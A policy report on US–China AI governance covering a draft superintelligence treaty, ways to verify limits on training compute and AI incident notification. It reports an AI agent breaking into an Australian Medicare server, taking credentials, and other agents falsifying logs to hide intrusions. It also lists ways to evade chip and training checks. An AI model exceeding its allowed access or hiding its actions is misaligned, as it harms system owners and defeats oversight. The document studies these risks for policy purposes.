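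A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days, ask for a short-notice "challenge" inspection and call for sanctions. The draft permits, as a last resort, cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes against any country developing superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. Members would promise not to retaliate, but few governments would keep that promise after a strike on their territory.

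The United States and China would control nearly every decision. They would form the first Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and have to approve each challenge inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, although refusing would raise suspicion. Middle powers would have much less say. A Japanese laboratory, for example, would need an American and a Chinese inspector to approve a run of 10^23 FLOP, and the Council could amend the agreement without Japan's vote.

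The restrictions would end once AI safety research had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that its methods worked on superintelligence. The draft also includes measures to discourage members from leaving early. The Council could cap chip production to prevent members from stockpiling chips before leaving. Members would need permission, normally refused, to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. A country that left would keep the chips already on its soil but lose its main suppliers, and it could face sabotage if it then tried to build superintelligence.

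### Promises that two rivals could check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, looks at how broad goals for AI can become concrete claims that another country can check. It draws on past cooperation between the United States and China.

Whether a limit on AI development can be verified depends partly on its wording. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking "with the intent" of giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither country trusts the other to judge intent. By contrast, a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a size that instruments can estimate. A promise to develop AI "responsibly"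 would probably fail as the hacking agreement did, but inspectors would have a quantity to measure if a country promised that a named data centre would train no model above 10^24 FLOP.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Going by the names, the first would rely mainly on people, such as auditors and inspectors, the second on mathematical evidence, and the third on devices built into chips or data centres. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, with help from governments and companies.

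The United States and China could jointly develop verification methods that both countries trust. If an American company designed a monitoring device alone, Chinese officials would suspect that it collected more than it should, and Americans would suspect the same of a Chinese device. Joint design and testing could start before the two governments agree on any limit.

This approach is easier to begin than the draft treaty because it can start with one site and one claim. But a few narrow promises would not stop a takeoff, and each country could continue its most dangerous work wherever the promises did not apply. The draft treaty covers much more, so it could fail in many more ways. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic about agreements between these two extremes. They think states could verify many AI agreements without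 speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment.

### Counting, locating and inspecting chips

Checking a limit on training takes five steps.

| Step | Main evidence | Secrets exposed | Ways to cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Production, sales and disposal records | Customers and order sizes | Divert new chips; report working chips as scrapped | Feasible for most new chips, patchy for those already sold |
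| Locate them | Signals from chips, satellite images, power use | A map of sites, useful to an attacker | Take chips offline or fake their signals | About a year for simple checks |
| Inspect the sites | Serial numbers, cabling, seals, cameras | Layout and security of the site | Move chips before a visit | Long practice in nuclear and chemical treaties, but no AI inspectorate |
| Establish what the chips are doing | Job logs, network traffic, power use | Model designs and customer data, perhaps weights | Disguise training as inference; leave jobs out of the log | People on site at first; secure automatic monitoring in perhaps two to five years |
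| Catch hidden stocks | Intelligence, whistleblowers, challenge inspections | Spying methods and military sites | Use small sites or military bases | Large sites probably findable; concealment little studied |

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow most new chips from the factory to the data centre. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. China's own chip industry would be harder to watch. Counting the chips already sold is harder still. If American officials had missed even 1% of the H100 equivalents in the United States in October 2025, they would have left about 10,800 uncounted.

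The next step is to find out where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on a chip's location, user and use that the US export-control bureau, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out within about a year. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. That may be enough to show which region the chip is in, but not which building. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could decline to update the software on their chips.

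Inspectors visit the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals between visits. A seal on a rack of chips could show that nobody had removed it, but not what the chips had computed.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

An operator could log every job along with a fingerprint of its input and output data, which is a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random, rerun them on a machine they trust and compare the fingerprints. If 5% of the logged jobs were false, 60 reruns would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

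Rerunning logged jobs can't reveal a job that the operator left out of the log. To detect one, inspectors need separate evidence of how hard the chips worked, such as records of network traffic and electricity use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists network taps and power monitors among the tools that still need development. The inspected country could worry that such a device was spying on it, and the inspectors could worry about tampering.

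A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than inference, so slower cables would let a site serve customers but not train a large model. Better methods for training across slow connections would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on such methods.

### Finding hidden stocks

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites evidence that outsiders can detect a facility of 10,000 H100 equivalents. It cautions that this figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest size that can be detected, and that researchers have paid too little attention to deliberate concealment.

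People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of evidence. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from punishment and offer them and their families asylum. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers and says that reports by developers cannot replace outside checks.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The time a cheater needs depends on the number of chips:

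time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)

A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% utilization. A thousand such chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen would take about five years. Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips because they assume 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast. The last column of the table follows their judgement.

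| Chips | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | Hard |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips is the hardest case, because it may escape notice and can still finish a banned run within a month. The 10,800 chips missing from the American count could finish the same run in less than three days, while the draft gives a suspected country five days to explain itself. Inspectors therefore can't rely on catching a run in progress and need to find the chips before one starts.

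A cheater would gain little from one such run at first, since anyone can already download models of that size. A run 100 times larger would be more worrying. It would take about eight years on 1,000 chips. Using 100,000 chips would cut that to about 29 days, but a site with that many chips is hard to hide.

A country could also break the agreement openly by expelling inspectors from a declared site of that size, which would give other members about a month to respond. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because the same chips also run useful AI. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild.

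### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this trend continued, a limit fixed at 10^24 FLOP would allow increasingly capable models.

| Years from now | FLOP needed to match a 10^24 run today | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
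| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 201 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days |

After about 4.2 years, a developer could train such a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, without telling anyone. The draft came out in November 2025, and its numbers are already out of date. On this trend, a developer could now roughly match DeepSeek-V3 with a 10^24 FLOP run.

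Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. AI agents may also speed up the trend. If the computation needed fell ninefold a year, the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1.

The coalition could keep lowering the limits, and the draft lets its technical head do so for 30 days without the Council's approval. But to keep pace for five years at the historical rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to less than a tenth of one. Ordinary computers could then exceed the limit, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. Their draft restricts research to avoid reaching that point.

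The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI development much just by running. They warned that controls would also have to cover inference if a model could automate a substantial part of AI research. METR's finding that AI research is speeding up at Anthropic, mostly because of AI, suggests that this point is near. Inspectors would then have to tell whether models running in a data centre were designing the next model or doing other work, such as writing tax software, which is much harder than detecting a training run.

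### Preparing before anyone wants a limit

Some verification methods need years of development. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring that a capable state couldn't secretly evade. Adding that monitoring to existing chips might take another year or two, provided governments already knew where those chips were. Governments that wait for an alarming model before starting this work would probably have to rely on inspectors, or switch off the chips they couldn't check.

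In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they want governments to prepare for it because the version they prefer would be impossible without preparation. That version would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI if AI research crossed an agreed danger threshold.

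A report for the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical skills. Middle powers can do some of this without permission from the United States or China. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute could help test monitoring devices on the Isambard-AI supercomputer to learn how much they slow down normal work and what they reveal.

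Keeping records of chip sales would be a cheap early step. Avellar and Grunewald's checks would help enforce existing export controls even if no treaty followed, and could later help monitor compliance with one. Each government would also need the legal power to stop a training run within its borders before it could promise to obey a limit.

### Whether cheating pays

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only for a country that is confident its rival is constrained too. Trust is unnecessary if the checks are good enough, but how good they must be depends on what a cheater could win. Cheating pays on average if

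(1 − chance of being caught) × gain from success > chance of being caught × loss if caught

If a government would gain ten times as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors must catch more than 91% of attempts to deter it. A single method is unlikely to do that. Five independent methods that each catch 40% of attempts would together catch 92%, because an attempt would go undetected only if all five failed. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a site inside a military base could evade most of them.

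Governments can also deter cheating by cutting off a cheater's supply of chips, which increases the loss, or by discovering the project early enough to stop it, which removes the gain. Scher and colleagues add that nobody gains by winning a race to a superintelligence that nobody can control, but this deters only leaders who believe it. A government confident that it could control its AI would expect an enormous gain from cheating, so checks that deter other governments might not be enough.

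Nuclear history suggests that a treaty can greatly limit a technology without stopping every country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence could not tolerate even one such failure, so the treaty they propose relies on force as a last resort. A treaty meant only to slow a takeoff by a year or two could tolerate more cheating.

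### Protecting secrets during inspections

Information gathered during an inspection could help a rival copy a model or attack a data centre. The draft treaty would let inspectors review training code and data on site, but not take away data or storage devices. Military sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong points to cryptography that can prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In principle, a company could prove that it ran a particular safety test, or that a training run stayed below a limit. Such proofs take a lot of extra computing, so checking a whole frontier training run this way is probably still impractical. They also don't show whether the company did another run elsewhere.

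Some information is less sensitive than companies suggest. Fist and colleagues think frontier developers in the United States and China already understand most general technical measurements, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. Stolen model weights, however, can be used immediately, so verification should avoid giving inspectors access to weights wherever possible.

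Hiding the locations of data centres is less realistic. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest are, though a complete register would still help an attacker find the smaller ones. Publishing detection methods is also risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could help people evade the rules or be misused for other purposes. For instance, a government could use a system for tracking researchers to silence its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and joint international control as safeguards, but these would work only if the same governments obeyed them.

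### Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government has the political will for their treaty. The United States would give up its lead. It has most of the world's AI compute, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would make much of that compute useless for training, because a country with 1,000 chips can reach the limit in a month. The United States would keep its advantage in inference.

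China has different reasons to refuse. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks Beijing may see a deal as a hidden attempt to contain its rise. He compares the situation to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be trying to catch up before it will negotiate limits. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, reports a similar warning from a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The piece argues against a grand bargain and recommends that each country see what the other fears and how it is managing the danger. Even that would require more openness, since only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year.

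These are good reasons to expect no comprehensive treaty soon, but they are weaker objections to limited agreements, which hostile great powers have signed before. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A first AI agreement could similarly cover only sites with more than 100,000 chips and leave smaller ones for later. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments are already discussing a channel for reporting AI incidents.

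Leaders' views could also change quickly after a serious accident, and Scher and colleagues hope to have measures ready if that happens. Having inspectors and tested equipment ready would help more than having a draft agreement, though a draft would also be useful.

### Accepting inspection for fear of sabotage

Fear could also push rivals towards openness. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no state can feel safe while a rival tries to build superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have reason to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already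 describes relations between the AI superpowers.

This arrangement can be stable only if states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. A country that lets rivals see into its data centres can show that a new site isn't a threat, and so avoid a mistaken attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this transparency, as well as building data centres far from cities and giving clear warnings about what would provoke sabotage. On this argument, a government might accept inspectors out of self-interest, even if it distrusted its rival and wasn't worried about losing control of AI.

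But a government that expected an attack might instead hide its chips or spread them over many sites, because inspectors would learn exactly where to strike. Openness is better only if the government believes its rivals will leave a harmless site alone, and it can't be sure of that in a crisis.

Governments would also find it hard to judge when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. With nuclear weapons, the attack that triggers retaliation is obvious, but AI progress is gradual and its most important stages take place inside companies. METR needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff to estimate how fast the company was progressing, and a foreign spy agency would have much less information. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

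Sabotage might also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Israel and the United States still considered the nuclear programme dangerous enough to bomb in 2025. AI weights are much easier to copy than centrifuges, so an attack that damaged one data centre might delay a project by only a few weeks. A larger attack on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Leaders might therefore doubt that a rival would carry out the threat, and refuse to open their data centres to inspectors.

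## Warning other governments of an AI incident

If an AI system breaks into computers in another country, the government there needs to know quickly so it can repair the damage and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Governments can agree on a duty of notification, which requires them to tell each other promptly when a specified event occurs. Australia had no such arrangement for AI when an OpenAI agent got into one of its health websites in June 2026, and it learned of the breach almost three months later.

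### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said it had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

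After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This website belongs to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. It read internal files and source code, retrieved credentials (such as passwords or access keys) and wrote files to the server.

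OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The old site held mostly aggregate figures, and the government has since closed it. On a more sensitive server, the agent could have done much more harm before anyone in Canberra heard about it.

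### Who knew what, and when

On 23 November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from a summary of these messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
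| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

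Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and the email to 10 September, 84 days apart. But 18 June is the date in America and 10 September is the date in Australia, so the actual gap was 83 days.

Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion into Services Australia for the first 54 days. The agency's own defences had missed it, and OpenAI started searching its old training runs only after nearly 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before notifying Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that it had wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it is better to send partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered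 the breach without OpenAI's email.

The first notice was inaccurate despite the extra time. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement eighteen days later it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

OpenAI also wrote to an unsuitable mailbox, one where members of the public report security flaws, and described the event as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later, and after the weekend they began checking whether the flaw was real. Albanese complained about both the delay and the mailbox in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). His own government was also slow, taking nine days from the email to get the news to his office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. Officials did not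 clearly understand what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Albanese announced the Medicare breach without knowing about dozens of other cases, some at US government sites. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Each organisation knew about its own case, but probably few people outside OpenAI knew how often this was happening.

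### A channel between Washington and Beijing

A similar accident between rivals could be more dangerous. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese government server, Chinese officials might well assume that the US government had sent it.

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency system for their governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Xi Jinping visited Washington the same month, and on 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a day later that both governments had confirmed it. They had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *US, China agree on AI incident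 channel* (2026) adds that they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

A notification mechanism goes further than a communication channel because it specifies when a government must send a warning. Neither the United States nor China has published a list of incidents to report or a deadline for reporting them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes the notification mechanism only as something Washington "proposed", so China may not have agreed to it.

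In mid-November the mechanism was still not working. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that the two governments had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Relying on such contact is a weak arrangement for an incident like the Medicare breach, which happened between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent had said the two sides would use the talks around November's APEC summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. By the start of December, neither government had announced that the channel was open.

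Bessent afterwards emphasised a different result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he also put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A small cyberattack or a single drone strike would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second.

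China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's description but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. Xi and President Biden made a clearer commitment when they met in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

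Trump told NBC that he and Xi also favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026)). So the September promise to set up an incident channel remains the firmest commitment, since both governments announced it. The understanding on military AI rests mainly on Bessent's television interview, and it would not cover an accident like the Medicare breach, in which no commander made a decision.

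Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the prospects for safety talks had probably worsened since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. A permanent contact point would partly solve that problem. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

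### The parts of a notification system

The table shows an illustrative system. Its trigger and two severity levels draw on suggestions experts made to VOA after the September summit.

| Part | Possible rule | Australian case |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | An AI system enters foreign computers without permission, or its developer loses control of it | Unauthorised access on 19 June |
| Severity threshold | Technical notice for any government or essential system; a call to leaders if lives or nuclear forces are at risk | Technical notice |
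| Deadline | 24 hours after the developer has good reason to suspect a breach, with corrections later | 29 days after OpenAI recorded it |
| Content | System affected, time, what the AI did, whether it has stopped, how to find its traces | Described the flaw and the files read; wrong about credentials |
| Recipient | A duty officer who is always reachable and must acknowledge the message | A public mailbox |
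| Protection of secrets | Only people who can repair the flaw receive its details | A summary by email, with the evidence offered in a briefing |
| Domestic duty to report | Developers must search their logs and tell both the victim and their own government | No such duty on AI developers in Australia |

The experts disagreed about what should count as an incident. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would include the Medicare breach. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would exclude the Medicare breach but include an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

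If OpenAI alone has had more than 100 incidents to report, leaders who heard about every one would soon stop paying attention. A system limited to disasters would miss minor breaches that are signs of a growing problem, and its staff would get little practice. A system with two levels would therefore be better. Technical staff could exchange notices about minor breaches, and the leaders would speak only in an emergency. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

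If a 24-hour deadline had run from when OpenAI recorded the breach, Services Australia would have received the email by 13 August, 28 days earlier than it did but still 55 days after the breach. To shorten that delay, developers would have to monitor their agents as they work and search old logs for incidents they missed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and alerted staff. Its search of past activity covers about 50 petabytes of data, costs more than $500,000 a day and uses around 7,000 chips, more than Britain's Isambard-AI has. Few smaller developers could afford such a search, so a law might require them to keep their logs and search them only when there is a reason.

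Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome it, and Anthropic said it would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Existing Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 12 hours of learning about them. That duty falls on the victim, so it doesn't help if the victim hasn't noticed the attack.

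A promise to report also needs a penalty for breaking it, because a company that keeps quiet may never be caught. Suppose admitting a breach costs $10 million in legal fees and lost business, while a hidden breach has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, in which case the company pays the same $10 million plus a fine. Hiding the breach is then cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $90 million. Protecting whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller fine would be enough.

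### Who should send the warning

A developer can warn a foreign victim faster than its own government can, and it knows more about what happened. But it can also send the warning to the wrong address or play down its own mistakes. Triolo argued that the United States and China would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, since neither government can pass on information it doesn't have. Trump's AI task force has already told American developers to report such incidents, but those reports help the Australian government only if US officials forward them.

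The White House might also want to protect American systems first, as it did when it asked companies to withhold models from British testers. Developers should therefore have to tell the victim and their own government at the same time. This may be harder between the United States and China, because American officials would not want a company to tell Beijing what its strongest unreleased model can do.

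A warning that fully describes how an agent broke into a server may show others how to break into every other server with the same software. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The first notice could give only the system affected, the time, and the internet addresses from which the agent acted, leaving out the model's design and how it found the flaw. The victim could then use these details to search its own records.

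But a short notice is also harder to believe. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. The sender could make its claim more credible by stopping the agent at once, so that the other government saw the intrusion end. Some methods for verifying limits on AI, such as sealed logs of what a data centre's chips have done, might eventually provide better evidence.

### The hotline of 1963

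During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct link, with teleprinters at both ends, a cable through northern Europe and a backup radio circuit. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send any.

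During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, not to join the fighting. A government whose AI agent had accidentally entered a rival's network would want to send a similar message. Operators tested the hotline every hour, so they would have noticed quickly if it failed.

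The hotline did not oblige the United States and the Soviet Union to report incidents to each other. In 1971 they agreed to give immediate notice of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could take the same steps, first opening a channel for AI incidents and then agreeing to mandatory reports once both sides trust it.

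A hotline between governments only helps if the other side answers. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. An AI hotline staffed by engineers might be more likely to stay open during a political dispute, because answering a technical notice would not look like a concession. Triolo suggested that the staff could work in existing AI safety institutes.

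### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination on their shoes, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force in October.

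The convention applies when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in a way that could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and send more details as it learns them, including the likely cause and expected spread. Every member must have a contact point available at all times. The convention contains most of the parts in the table above, but it sets no deadline in hours and has no fines.

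Governments have a mixed record of warning each other about nuclear accidents. Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the IAEA on the day it began in March 2011. A few weeks later, South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, laboratories across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied being the source, and no government ever reported an accident that explained the cloud.

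### When nobody knows whose system it was

Even in 2017, governments knew something had happened, because radioactive material sets off detectors wherever the wind carries it. An AI agent may leave only a few odd lines in a server's records, or it may delete them. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that hides an AI accident is therefore much less likely to be found out than the Soviet Union was in 1986.

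A victim that notices an attack may not be able to tell whether an AI was responsible, let alone whose. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke only of "indications" that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. The location of a nuclear accident also makes it clear which state should report it. But an American company's agent could run in a Norwegian data centre and break into a server in Brazil. Under a rule based on location, Norway would have to send the warning, although its government would probably know nothing about the agent.

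It would make more sense to put the duty on the developer and the state whose law governs it. Both should have to report some accidents that have not yet affected anyone abroad, for the same reason that the nuclear convention covers releases that may cross a border. If a company loses control of an agent with internet access, even a few hours' warning could let other governments disconnect their most sensitive systems. The duty should also cover unreleased models, since a rule limited to products on sale would have missed the Medicare breach.

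Victims also need a way to ask others what caused an incident. In 2017 the IAEA asked its members whether they knew of a release that could explain the ruthenium. A government that finds a strange intrusion could send its traces to a shared register, and each developer would have to search its logs for a match within a few days. Albanese could also have learned from the register that Australia's case was one of dozens. The countries that backed a joint call for control of frontier AI in September could start a register without waiting for the United States and China. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries backed the call, including Australia and Singapore.

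Such a register would work best for models that companies run on their own servers, where they can log everything an agent does. It would do little about open-weight models, because only the person running a copy has its logs, and that person may be the attacker.

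## Agreements open to states now, and the case for joining early

Some governments have begun signing joint texts on frontier AI without waiting for an agreement between the United States and China. Finland and Norway launched one at the United Nations in September 2026, and the US State Department brought nine partners together behind another in November. Both are easy to sign but entitle signatories to little, so the case for joining early depends mostly on what they might become.

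### What the two texts contain

The official version of the September text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Some reports, such as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, wrongly counted 22 countries.

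The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined.

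The November text is the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full. It came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The signatories declare that they share the task of protecting sensitive technology and the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, from ports to power grids. Sensitive technology means goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.

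The United States and nine partners had signed the declaration as of 15 November. The State Department's announcement and VOA both list the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times on the day of the signing, counted eight. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

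| | Call for Control | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States and nine partners |
| Main concern | Dangerous models | Theft, disruption and dependence in supply chains |
| What governments take on | Coordinating standards and sharing incident reports | Protecting technology and infrastructure; setting up working groups |
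| Legal force | None | A statement of shared understanding, with no penalties |
| Promised benefit | None guaranteed; it asks for wider access to expertise and testing | None guaranteed; it recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access" |
| Missing | The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan | China and, at first, every EU member |

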